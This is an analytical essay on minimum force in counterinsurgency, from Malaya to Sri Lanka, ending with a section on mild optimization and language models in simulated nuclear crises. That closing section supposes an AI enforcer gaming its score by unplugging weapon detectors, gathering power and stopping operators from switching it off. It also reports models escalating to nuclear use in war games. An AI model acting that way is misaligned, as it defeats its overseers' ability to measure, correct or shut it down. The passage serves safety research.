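Keeping the rules secret may not stop opponents from exploiting them. In 2017 a Pentagon spokesman told Linehan that the military generally does not discuss how it defines self-defence at the tactical level, because that could inform the enemy. ISAF also classified the details of its rules, but American troops in Marja were convinced that the Taliban understood the restrictions anyway.

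An opponent can work out a rule by watching. Suppose he sees soldiers hold their fire 30 times in a row when a man walks away unarmed. If the chance of a shot were 10% each time, he would see such a run only about 4% of the time, so he can be fairly sure the risk is lower. Keeping the rule secret delays this learning and works best for situations that seldom arise.

UN missions have the added difficulty that they must keep their rules of engagement confidential while showing attackers that they are willing to use force. A mission can do both by announcing that it will defend a camp without revealing exactly when its troops may open fire.

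Civilians also need to know some of the rules. In Marja, a man ran towards Marines during a gun battle. They shouted, fired a flare and then a warning shot, and when he kept running they killed him. Officers later said he appeared to have been mentally ill and to have panicked. Publicizing the rules might not have saved him, but a driver who knows what a flare means has a better chance of stopping in time. A force can teach civilians its warning signals and stopping lines and still keep its conditions for an air strike secret.

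### Faster help and obstacles

A reserve reduces the gain from staying below a threshold only if it arrives before the attack ends. Helicopters that need 90 minutes to identify a target have little effect on gunmen who leave after 20. Faster help requires more aircraft on standby and more people who can identify targets, and a force that saves time by checking less will hit more civilians. In 2017 the Pentagon moved American advisers to smaller Afghan units, partly so that air power would reach the units doing the fighting. Linehan warned that strikes would still depend heavily on local partners to mark targets.

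Obstacles such as walls and locked gates stop attacks without force against anyone, so an opponent gains little by staying below the threshold for violence. Such measures can still do harm. In the districts around Kandahar City in 2010, troops consulted communities beforehand and carried out smaller, planned operations. Civilian casualties in Kandahar province rose by 11% that year, compared with 78% in Helmand. But the troops also flattened houses to dispose of bombs, and destroyed buildings where farmers dried grapes to keep the Taliban from using them as fortifications. One elder asked what use peace would be to him if he had lost his house and garden.

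## Whole campaigns: were insurgencies beaten by restraint or by coercion?

Restraint in Afghanistan helped ISAF get tips about roadside bombs, and it also let some gunmen drop their rifles and walk away. Neither effect decided the war. Foreign troops fought under tight limits after 2009 and looser ones after 2017, and the Taliban still took Kabul in 2021. Researchers have to compare whole campaigns to find out which approach wins, which is harder than comparing villages because there have been only a few dozen campaigns and they differ in almost every way.

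Britain was long the standard example of winning through restraint. After 1945 it fought communist guerrillas in Malaya, Mau Mau rebels in Kenya, and EOKA, a group in Cyprus that wanted union with Greece. Many historians credited British successes partly to a tradition of minimum force. When the US Army's staff college rebuilt its counterinsurgency course after Vietnam, it taught Malaya and Oman as successes and France's war in Algeria as a failure, according to Small Wars Journal.

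### Did Britain use minimum force?

The principle of minimum force dates back at least to early 19th-century Britain, where officers who faced riots had to use no more force than necessary. One general complained in 1837 that he might be shot for holding back or hanged for going too far. The principle gained importance in the empire after British troops fired on a peaceful crowd at Amritsar, India, in 1919 and killed hundreds of people. The historian Thomas Mockaitis, its best-known defender, thought its importance to British counterinsurgency would be hard to exaggerate.

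Reis (2011), in *The Myth of British Minimum Force in Counterinsurgency Campaigns during Decolonisation (1945–1970)*, did not find the principle of minimum force in the manuals the army wrote for Malaya and Kenya, or in its first general manual on counterinsurgency, which appeared in 1970 and promised "swift, devastating retaliation" for road ambushes. The principle came from separate rules on helping the police with riots. In Kenya, officials had a new edition of those rules ready in 1952, but the military objected to publishing it during an insurgency because it would confuse the troops. General Erskine, the commander there, reported that minimum force applied only in areas away from the main fighting. In the "prohibited areas", he wrote, troops could operate "on a straightforward war basis".

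The emergency regulations in Malaya allowed soldiers to shoot without warning in war areas, and to shoot captured insurgents to prevent their escape. Reis points out that the second power could cover summary executions. In December 1948 British soldiers killed 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali, and the authorities said the men had been trying to escape.

In Malaya, though, Britain relied mainly on controlling where people lived and what they ate. Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), describes how soldiers arrived at dawn, rounded up everyone in a settlement, burned it, and moved the inhabitants to a fortified camp, where guards searched them twice a day. Britain resettled more than 500,000 people between 1950 and 1960, including about a quarter of the ethnic Chinese population, and deported another 31,249 between 1948 and 1955. In some areas shops could sell rice only after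 cooking it, because cooked rice spoils before anyone can carry it to guerrillas in the jungle.

Coercion was worse in Kenya, where the colonial government detained tens of thousands of people and hanged more than 1,000. In 2013 the British government acknowledged that the colonial administration had tortured detainees, and paid about £20 million to some 5,200 survivors.

Mockaitis replied to an earlier critic that the abuses in Kenya were untypical and mostly committed by local militias. The historian Huw Bennett thinks commanders chose harsh measures because they expected them to work. A fairer objection to Reis is that officers may have learned the principle elsewhere, since the staff college still taught from the older pamphlet on imperial policing. Reis answers by citing two lectures General Stockwell gave there. In 1950 Stockwell told his audience to treat the pamphlet as the only source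 of general principles, but in 1953 he followed the new Malayan manual and didn't mention the pamphlet. British practice did have some limits. The manual's second edition banned threats to get confessions and warned troops not to treat cleared land as a free-fire zone. Still, the revisionists have the stronger argument about Malaya and Kenya. *Myths and Realities of Minimum Force in British Counterinsurgency Doctrine and Practice* (Boer, 2013) extends their argument to Cyprus.

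If Britain only professed restraint, its victories are not evidence that restraint wins, nor are they good evidence that killing does. Resettlement and food rationing worked by separating guerrillas from their suppliers. As in El Salvador's mass arrests, the state coerced many innocent people but shot relatively few. Such methods may comply with a narrow rule about when soldiers can fire, but they would be hard to justify as necessary. The second protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids governments to order civilians to move because of a civil war unless their safety or imperative military reasons demand it.

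### RAND's comparison of 59 insurgencies

The broadest comparison of campaigns is *Paths to Victory* (2013), published by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. It covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. It treats 59 of them as core cases, excluding one with no clear outcome and those that RAND judged were decided by the end of colonialism or apartheid. The core cases include Malaya but not Kenya or Cyprus.

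For each case, the researchers wrote a history and coded nearly 300 factors, such as whether the government reduced corruption or punished whole communities. They then tested 24 ideas about how to win. Seventeen had strong support, meaning that governments that applied them nearly always did better. One of these was legitimacy in the use of force, the closest of the 24 to minimum force. Six had only minimal support, including resettlement, the measure Malaya is famous for.

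The evidence was strongly against one approach, which RAND called "crush them" and defined as escalating repression combined with collective punishment. Of the 33 governments that tried it, 23 lost. RAND's totals imply that only eight of the other 26 lost.

RAND also sorted the cases by what governments emphasized. Those on the "iron fist" path concentrated on eliminating insurgents, while those on the "motive-focused" path gave at least equal attention to the reasons people rebelled.

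| Approach | Cases | Share the government won |
|---|---|---|
| Iron fist | 44 | 32% |
| Motive-focused | 15 | 73% |

These percentages imply 25 government victories, but another table in the same volume lists 28. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, because even if all three missing victories belonged to the iron fist group, its share would rise only to 39%. Luck is also unlikely to explain the gap in the table, since a gap that wide would appear less than 1% of the time if the approach made no difference.

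The motive-focused governments fought the insurgents as well as addressing grievances. No government on either path won unless it overmatched its opponents, meaning that by the decisive phase it was strong enough to force them to fight as guerrillas rather than as a regular army. The quality of troops seemed to matter more than their number.

Every winning government also cut the insurgents' tangible support, which includes recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places to hide. Popular support mattered less. Governments won 12 of the 14 cases in which they cut off tangible support but the insurgents kept the people's sympathy. They lost all three cases in which most people favoured the government but tangible support kept reaching the insurgents. RAND's findings suggest that civilians' help is only one way to cut off an insurgency, so an army that can do it another way, such as by closing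 a border, can win without popular support.

### Problems with coding wars

RAND's researchers also built a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. When they subtracted the number of bad practices from the number of good ones in the decisive phase of each war, every winner scored at least 2 and every loser scored below zero. A perfect result across 59 wars is suspicious, because the people who did the coding knew how each war had ended, and some of the good practices come close to describing victory, such as establishing and then expanding secure areas, and having the support of most people in the area of conflict. A government that is winning will usually meet both criteria, whatever caused it to win. The researchers also tested the scorecard on the cases they had used to develop it, so its accuracy on other wars is unknown.

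Overmatch has the same problem. A government whose enemies can meet it in open battle is already close to defeat, so it is not very surprising that no such government won.

Strength may also explain the gap between the two approaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments with overmatch win 80% of the time under either approach, and governments without it never win. If 90% of motive-focused governments have overmatch but only 40% of iron fist governments do, their win rates will be 72% and 32%, almost exactly what RAND found, even though the approach had no effect. Such a pattern could easily arise, since a strong and competent state has the means to build clinics and investigate abuses, while a failing one may have little to use except artillery. Governments may also turn to collective punishment because they are already losing. A fairer test would compare restrained and brutal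 governments of similar strength, which RAND's headline rates don't do.

"Iron fist" also describes what a campaign emphasizes. RAND reports that iron-fist campaigns almost always involved atrocities, but a government could in principle focus entirely on catching insurgents and still obey every rule of proportionality. The evidence against "crush them" is therefore more relevant to minimum force than the comparison of the two paths is.

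An earlier RAND study of 30 of these wars found that repression often won a phase of a war but generally did not bring lasting success. A commander who judged his methods after a year could therefore sincerely believe they were working.

### Hazelton's rival account

Jacqueline Hazelton, a political scientist, disagrees with this explanation of victory. In her 2017 article she argues that governments beat insurgencies by doing three things. They make deals with rival elites, such as warlords or traditional rulers, who provide intelligence and fighters in return for money, office or impunity. They control civilians by force to stop food and recruits from reaching the insurgents. And they attack the insurgents until they can't or won't keep fighting. In her view, governments can win without popular support or reforms for ordinary people.

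Hazelton called this the coercion theory and later renamed it compellence theory. Her version depends on violence, although Small Wars Journal notes that some writers use "compellence" for threats without actual violence. *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton 2021) applies the theory to more campaigns that others present as models of good governance, including the Greek Civil War and the defeat of the Huk rebels in the Philippines.

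In Malaya, Britain first planned a union that would give all residents equal rights. Malay leaders feared losing power to the Chinese and Indian communities, which together made up half the population. In 1948 Britain gave way and created a federation that protected the sultans' privileges and restricted other groups' voting rights. Hazelton argues that force had already broken the insurgency by 1952, when the most systematic aid to resettled villagers began.

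She gives a similar account of Dhofar, a poor region of Oman where British officers led the sultan's army against rebels until 1975. The army surrounded the regional capital with barbed wire, burned crops, and made some wells undrinkable with chlorine. By the end, mined barriers and clearing operations had separated the rebels in the west from 85 to 90% of civilians and their supplies. The crucial deal was an amnesty. Former rebels formed militias that knew the mountains, the language and the people their old comrades depended on.

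El Salvador's government used more indiscriminate violence than either. From 1979 its army bombed villages, tortured suspects and emptied whole districts, but it did not cut the rebels off from the rest of the population, and the government made no deals with rival elites. The war ended in a negotiated peace in 1992. Hazelton concludes that brutality was not enough there without the other parts of her formula.

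She chose these cases because supporters of good governance cite them as their best examples. That is a sensible way to test whether reform and care for civilians are necessary, since a government that won without them would show that they aren't. But she studied only governments that survived, so her evidence can't show that coercion makes victory more likely. Her design excludes cases like RAND's 23 governments that tried to crush their opponents and lost. It also excludes ethnic wars and insurgents who live mainly on foreign aid or smuggled diamonds.

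Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, agrees that Malaya is weak evidence for good governance but thinks it is equally weak evidence for coercion, because Britain had too many other advantages. The guerrillas were geographically isolated and had no foreign backer, and the Korean War caused a boom in tin and rubber that enriched the colony during the worst years of the fighting. Fitzsimmons also disputes the claims that Britain made no reforms and that it had effectively won by 1949. Hazelton's own figures support him on the date, since insurgent incidents averaged 507 a month in 1951 and fell to 89 by 1954, after most of the resettlement. The guerrillas' leader, Chin Peng, thought their decline began in 1949–50, mainly because they lost contact with the people in the guarded villages. This fits Hazelton's claim that controlling civilians mattered, but not her claim that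 the war was over before aid and political change could contribute.

Two other reviewers, David Ucko and Jason Fritz, accused Hazelton of attacking a straw man. According to Fitzsimmons, they argued that traditional writers on counterinsurgency never relied only on reforms that benefit everyone, so elite bargains don't refute them. Fitzsimmons adds an example of a universal reform that may have helped: in 1970 South Vietnam gave tenant farmers the land they worked, including farmers who had sympathised with the Viet Cong. A former Communist official told an interviewer that year that the land reform plans were one of three changes that made it much harder to gather food, information and recruits in the villages.

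Hazelton and RAND disagree about reform, but both find that a government can win without popular support and that it must cut insurgents off from their supplies. RAND also found that resettlement was only weakly linked to victory, as were amnesties and rewards, which are one form of elite bargain. This counts against treating Hazelton's formula as a general rule, although the formula may describe Malaya and Dhofar fairly well.

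### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

Britain faced another insurgency at home from 1969, when it sent soldiers to Northern Ireland. The Provisional IRA wanted to end British rule, loyalist groups fought to keep it, and more than 3,600 people had died by 1998. Because the conflict was long and well documented, researchers can compare different measures the same government used against the same opponent.

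LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, examined how six highly visible measures affected republican attacks from 1969 to 1992. The measures included a curfew in the Falls district of Belfast, detention without trial, and the killing of IRA members in ambushes. Their statistical model estimated whether the next attack came sooner or later after each measure. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three measures appeared to increase the risk of further attacks and two had no effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, appeared to reduce the risk.

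Motorman began on 31 July 1972, when soldiers with bulldozers and armoured vehicles cleared the barricades around the "no-go areas" that republicans controlled in Belfast and Londonderry. The government had warned the public that a large operation was coming, and most IRA members left the areas or hid their weapons. Soldiers shot two people dead, very few for an operation of that size. Motorman closely resembled the occupation of Alemão in 2010, and the similarity suggests that Lessing's prediction about gangs and overwhelming force applies to at least some rebels.

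One successful measure out of six is weak evidence. July 1972 was also the deadliest month of the whole conflict, so attacks would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. The measures also overlapped, and Britain introduced them in response to violence. But the same difficulties apply to all six, and the measure with the best result relied more on troop numbers and presence than on killing or imprisonment.

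Historians draw different lessons from the peace in Northern Ireland. Mockaitis counted the campaign among the successes of minimum force, while Boer thinks British disregard for human rights prolonged the war. The IRA announced a ceasefire in August 1994, after a quarter of a century of conflict, and by then its political leaders had decided they could gain more from negotiations. They might have decided this sooner if the troops had behaved better, but no one has found a way to test this.

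### Sri Lanka, 2009

Sri Lanka's war against the Tamil Tigers is the strongest counterexample to the claim that victory requires restraint. The Tigers wanted a separate state for the country's Tamil minority. They governed territory, used suicide bombers, and had a small navy and a few light aircraft. In May 2009, after 26 years of war, the army killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, and destroyed the group, which has not returned.

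In the final months of the war, the army trapped the Tigers and hundreds of thousands of civilians on a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. The Tigers shot people who tried to leave. The government declared "no fire zones" and then shelled them, and shells repeatedly hit hospitals. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians could have died. The government disputed such figures. After the war, it confined nearly 300,000 survivors in guarded camps for months.

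Sri Lanka's last campaign against the Tamil Tigers, which began in 2006, was clearly not minimum force, and no backlash strong enough to revive the insurgency has followed. It is less clear how much the killing of civilians contributed to the victory. Government forces had treated Tamils brutally for decades without winning. In July 1983 mobs murdered at least hundreds of Tamils, with officials' complicity, and many young men then joined the Tigers. By the last campaign, several other things had changed. The Tigers' eastern commander had defected with thousands of fighters. Many foreign governments had banned the group and obstructed its fundraising. The government had greatly enlarged the army, and its navy sank the ships that carried the Tigers' weapons. In RAND's terms, Sri Lanka had gained overmatch and cut off tangible support, and in Hazelton's, it had also made a deal with a rival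 elite.

None of those changes required soldiers to shell a hospital. By early 2009 the Tigers had lost their capital and nearly all their land. They were already close to defeat when the worst killing came, and a restrained army might have surrounded them and waited.

But waiting also had risks. The Tigers had used earlier ceasefires to rearm, and foreign governments were pressing for another. The Tigers' leaders might have escaped by sea. Civilians in the enclave were already short of food and medicine, and a long siege would also have killed many of them. The Tigers were using civilians as shields on a huge scale, and an army that refused to fire through them might have had to accept a pause. Disregard for civilians may therefore have turned a probable victory into a complete one, though the evidence doesn't settle whether it was necessary.

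Some scholars question whether Sri Lanka's victory was only military. Lewis, Heathershaw and Megoran (2018), in *Illiberal peace*, argue that researchers have too often classified such cases as military victories and overlooked the authoritarian politics that keeps order afterwards. Ucko finds in *‘The People are Revolting’* that authoritarian governments also mobilise supporters, spread a story about the war and turn military gains into political ones. A democracy that copied only the shelling would leave out these political measures.

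### Restraint, strength and the meaning of success

None of these campaigns suggests that restraint can make up for military weakness. RAND found no government that won without overmatching the insurgents militarily, however well it behaved. Careful troops may get more tips from civilians, but the government still needs forces that can act on them.

Restraint combined with superior strength has the best record. Most governments that addressed grievances while they fought won, and in Northern Ireland the measure that seems to have worked involved many troops and little shooting. The Marines' villages in Vietnam, where strong forces used less firepower than the Army, also fit this pattern. Because strong states find restraint easier, some of this success must come from their strength. There is good evidence that restraint does not usually prevent a strong force from winning, but weaker evidence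 that restraint causes the victory.

Unrestrained force sometimes succeeds. RAND counted 33 governments that tried to crush their opponents, and ten of them won. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers, and attacks fell in the Chechen villages that Russia shelled. A policy that fails seven times in ten is still a poor choice, unless the governments that chose it would have lost anyway. Where it succeeded, as in Sri Lanka, the government had usually isolated its opponents as well. Most ways of doing this, such as blockades, informers, defectors and border controls, don't require massacres, but they often involve coercing civilians. Britain's record in Malaya suggests that controlling civilians can help win a war even when it makes the government unpopular.

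How these campaigns rank depends on what counts as success. RAND counts a case as a win if the government prevailed or had the better of a mixed outcome. Hazelton's formal definition is stricter, requiring insurgents to be "destroyed, co-opted, or reduced to irrelevance in numbers and capability". But she chose her cases by asking only whether the government had prevented a takeover and whether five years had passed without serious new violence.

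| Campaign | What happened to the insurgents | What happened to their cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malaya | Britain reduced them to small bands in the jungle | Malaya became independent in 1957, but not communist |
| Kenya | Britain had broken the revolt by 1956 | Kenya became independent in 1963 |
| South Vietnam | The Viet Cong were weak after 1968 | North Vietnam's regular army conquered the country in 1975 |
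| El Salvador | They fought the army to a stalemate and disarmed under a peace deal | They became a legal party |
| Northern Ireland | The IRA stopped fighting and later disarmed | The province stayed British, under a shared government |
| Sri Lanka | The army destroyed them | Tamils gained no state and little autonomy |

Britain defeated the rebels in Kenya but left seven years later, so the campaign could be called a military victory or a colonial failure. The Viet Cong's decline after 1968 did not save the South Vietnamese government. Hazelton counts El Salvador as a negotiated success because the government survived, but the war hardly meets her formal definition of one, since the rebels were still a serious army when they signed the peace. The former rebels' candidate won the country's presidential election in 2009.

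## What mild optimization limits, and how current AI systems behave in conflicts

Sri Lanka's government wanted to eliminate the Tamil Tigers and gave little weight to the civilians caught in the fighting. An AI enforcer might give civilians no weight at all if its designers scored it only on the violations it stopped. Suppose such a system guards a camp for displaced people and loses a point for every weapon that detectors find inside. It would score well by searching cars at the gate, better by shutting the gate to everyone, including the food lorries, and best by unplugging the detectors, because they would then find no weapons.

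Researchers call this specification gaming: a system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they intended. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects real cases from simulations. A program learning a boat-racing game circled to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures meant to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Those mistakes hurt nobody, and the designers could correct the score and start again, but an armed enforcer's mistakes might be harder to undo.

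A system pushed to stop every violation also has reason to gather power. More cameras would catch a few more smugglers, and so would control of the phone network. Preventing its operators from switching it off would help too, because it can't stop violations while it is off. The incentive to gather power grows as the enforcer gets closer to its goal, because ordinary measures stop the careless violators first and leave the determined ones. This argument is theoretical, but it is a main reason some researchers want AI systems that settle for less than the best plan they could find.

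### Satisficing and penalties for side effects

The oldest approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. The camp's designers could tell the enforcer to accept any plan that keeps out 90% of weapons. It would then have no reason to chase the last smuggler. But shutting the gate would also meet the target, so the enforcer might do that instead. *New paper* (2015), a post by the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses another objection. A satisficer might build a maximizer, a system that looks for the best plan, because a maximizer would very probably reach the target.

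Designers can also subtract points for changes that the task did not call for:

net score = task score − *w* × side effects.

Suppose that searching cars earns 80 points and has side effects of 5, while shutting the gate earns 95 and has side effects of 40. If *w*, the weight on side effects, is 1, searching cars scores 75 and shutting the gate scores 55. Side effects are hard to measure. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises a plan for changing how well the system could pursue a range of other goals, because a sharp rise in that ability usually means the system has gained power.

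A penalty changes what the system searches for, but the system still searches as hard as it can. If a third plan earns 95 and causes damage that the measure doesn't detect, the system will choose that plan.

### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to limit the damage from unforeseen errors. It starts from a reference distribution *D*, which gives the probability that some trusted source would choose each plan. For the camp, *D* might describe what experienced human officers would do. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, favoring the plans that officers use more often.

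Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of plan *a* under the reference distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. In Carey's formal definition, each plan inside the best fraction has

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*,

except that a plan on the boundary gets only the probability left over. Every plan below the boundary has *Q*(*a*) = 0. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. If *q* is 0.01, the limit is 100 times.

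Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of a plan, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. If this cost is never negative, adding it up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times the officers'. If the officers' plans cause an average of 2 units of hidden harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes at most 20 on average, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 200. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, as long as they can trust the officers to cause little of it.

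The same limit answers the objection to satisficing. Officers almost never hand their job to a newly built maximizer, so *D* gives that plan a tiny probability and the quantilizer will rarely choose it. The quantilizer copies the officers at *q* = 1 and becomes a maximizer as *q* approaches zero, but even then it can choose only plans that officers might use.

The guarantee can fail because a score can leave out benefits as well as harms. Officers who chat with residents may prevent trouble that no detector records, and this benefit may offset unrecorded harm elsewhere in their work. A quantilizer that ranks plans by the number of weapons detected could drop the chatting and keep the harm. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, quantilizing loses its guarantee, and only copying the reference distribution keeps one.

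Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Systems trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three, and quantilizers did better on the true goal. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, a car between hills and a pinball game. The mathematical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so these results provide little evidence about how tightly it holds in practice.

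### The price of the guarantee

Suppose one reference plan in 10,000 would stop a particular smuggler. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make that plan at most 100 times as likely, so it picks the plan at most one time in 100, even if it correctly predicts that the plan would work.

| Fraction *q* | Highest chance of picking the plan that works | Ceiling on hidden cost, as a multiple of the officers' |
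|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 |

Designers who want to catch this smuggler more often have to accept a proportionally higher ceiling on hidden harm. The formula also treats good and terrible plans alike. If one plan in 10,000 is a massacre that scores well, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may choose it one time in 100.

Against an ordinary smuggler, a mild optimizer may be as effective as a full optimizer. If 1 in 50 of the plans an officer might choose would stop him, and these plans rank at the top, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 always picks one of them. It loses the most effectiveness against an opponent whom only a very unusual plan can stop. Determined adversaries are likely to be such opponents, since they have had time to adapt to what officers usually do.

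An adaptive opponent can also break the cost guarantee. The proof assumes that a plan *a* has the same cost *c*(*a*) whoever chooses it and however often. Suppose human officers spread their patrols evenly over 100 roads. An ambush on any one road would catch a patrol only one time in 100, so a gang doesn't bother to set one, and the officers' hidden cost is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes the top-scoring road every time, so the gang notices and waits there. The patrol is ambushed, even though the formula limits its cost to 100 times zero.

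MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that small departures from the reference compound. If the enforcer quantilizes each day's plan separately with *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence of three plans can become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as under the officers. It could instead quantilize over plans for the whole year, but then the limit of 100 applies to the year's decisions taken together. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions made step by step, replacing the hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. The extension generalises quantilizing in repeated games with independent costs, but the costs would not be independent if a gang learned from each patrol.

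### Limits on action and limits on search

Minimum force and mild optimization limit different things. Minimum force restricts which actions a police commander may take, but not how cleverly she plans. During a siege, she can compare a thousand plans and choose the best lawful one. If one plan in 10,000 would end the siege without a shot, the rule gives her reason to find and use it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would use that plan at most one time in 100, even though the plan harms nobody.

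A quantilizer has no rule against any particular act. If one in 1,000 of the officers' plans in its reference distribution includes beating a suspect, and beatings raise the score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may select a beating one time in ten. It will never select one if the officers' plans never include one. The reference distribution can therefore pass on a limit on force, but only to the extent that the officers obeyed it.

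The two kinds of limit can conflict. Necessity forbids force when a gentler method would do, so a commander has to look for gentler methods. A system that stops at the first adequate plan may miss a gentler one. Designers could reduce this risk by counting harm in the score, or by removing unlawful plans before the system quantilizes over the rest. With both limits, the enforcer would lose the forbidden plans and most of its chances to use the rare good ones. These points follow from the definitions, and no experiment has tested them on an enforcer.

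### Language models in simulated crises

Today's most widely used AI systems are language models, which are not quantilizers. An engineer could approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing 100 answers from a model and keeping the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this adds little. Keeping the best of 100 answers narrows the field about as much as halving it six or seven times, while the upper limit on expected harm rises a hundredfold. A developer who wants more capability could probably get it more cheaply by training a larger model for longer.

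The available evidence therefore concerns ordinary models, which learn any moderation they have from training and instructions. Much of it comes from simulated wars. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), had a language model play eight countries at once. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, showed some escalation. The countries tended to build up their arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human feedback.

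Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of this game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Simple instructions reduced the violence a good deal. The average escalation score, 6.37 by default, fell by 57% when the model had to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting. Scores still climbed during the two weeks, reaching 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. The game didn't record whether countries achieved their aims, so it can't show whether restraint made them less likely to do so.

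Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Cutting it almost to zero reduced the average score by 48%. Randomness doesn't ensure moderation, because a model that chooses more randomly will sometimes choose nuclear attack when that is an option. A quantilizer also chooses at random, so its choice is safe only to the extent that the reference plans are.

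### A restrained model in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

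| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the game replaced its chosen action with a more violent one, as it sometimes did to simulate accidents. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of various sizes, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

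GPT-5.2's record gives indirect evidence on whether a model will keep to a moderate course over a long run. In games without a deadline, it usually stayed below nuclear use, and it lost all four games against other models. Its opponents learned that its actions matched its signals of restraint, so they escalated safely. In one scenario against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

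In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time, and it won six of eight against the other models. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change in behavior.

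The results are weaker evidence that restraint loses, because the game's rules nearly guarantee that it will. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to how much more escalatory it was. The game has no villagers who might inform on a brutal army or join its enemies. A restrained player therefore can't gain the benefits that restraint brought some human forces, but an opponent can always exploit that restraint.

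People escalate in such games too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. In the three exercises with a second round, both the models and the students chose more severe actions in that round than in the first, so at least part of the rise must be a response to how the crises unfolded. But the models picked the same action as the students less often in the second round (16 to 33% of the time) than in the first (25 to 54%).

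### Does the model escalate, or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar violence when they simulated their own nuclear crisis. Two AI players, Red and Blue, disputed a border, set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. They made some nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis, and they found one again after League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used their nuclear weapons.

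League and Dawson suggest that the objective may drive escalation more than the model's disposition does. Other analysts blame training data, which contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. The experiment included too few runs of each version to distinguish between these explanations. If the objective does drive escalation, that is a problem for an AI enforcer, which by definition has an objective. A target such as "keep violations below 5%" might produce less escalation than "stop all violations", but these games did not compare partial aims with total ones.

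Researchers can repeat single questions far more often than whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, asked eight models for advice and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of those GLM-4.7 answers recommended threatening to use the weapons rather than using them.

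Those percentages look much lower than Payne's, but a model makes many choices in each game. If a model had an independent 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would have a 71% chance of choosing one at least once in 15 turns. An enforcer that makes thousands of decisions would need a far lower rate per decision.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times with the options shuffled, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation (58% of answers) and the most likely to recommend an actual nuclear strike (1.9%). An average can therefore make a model look moderate when it often recommends no escalation and occasionally recommends something extreme.

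The country a model was advising made a large difference. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with a Washington think tank, reports in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The benchmark can't show whether the difference between countries is bias or a reasonable response to their different positions.

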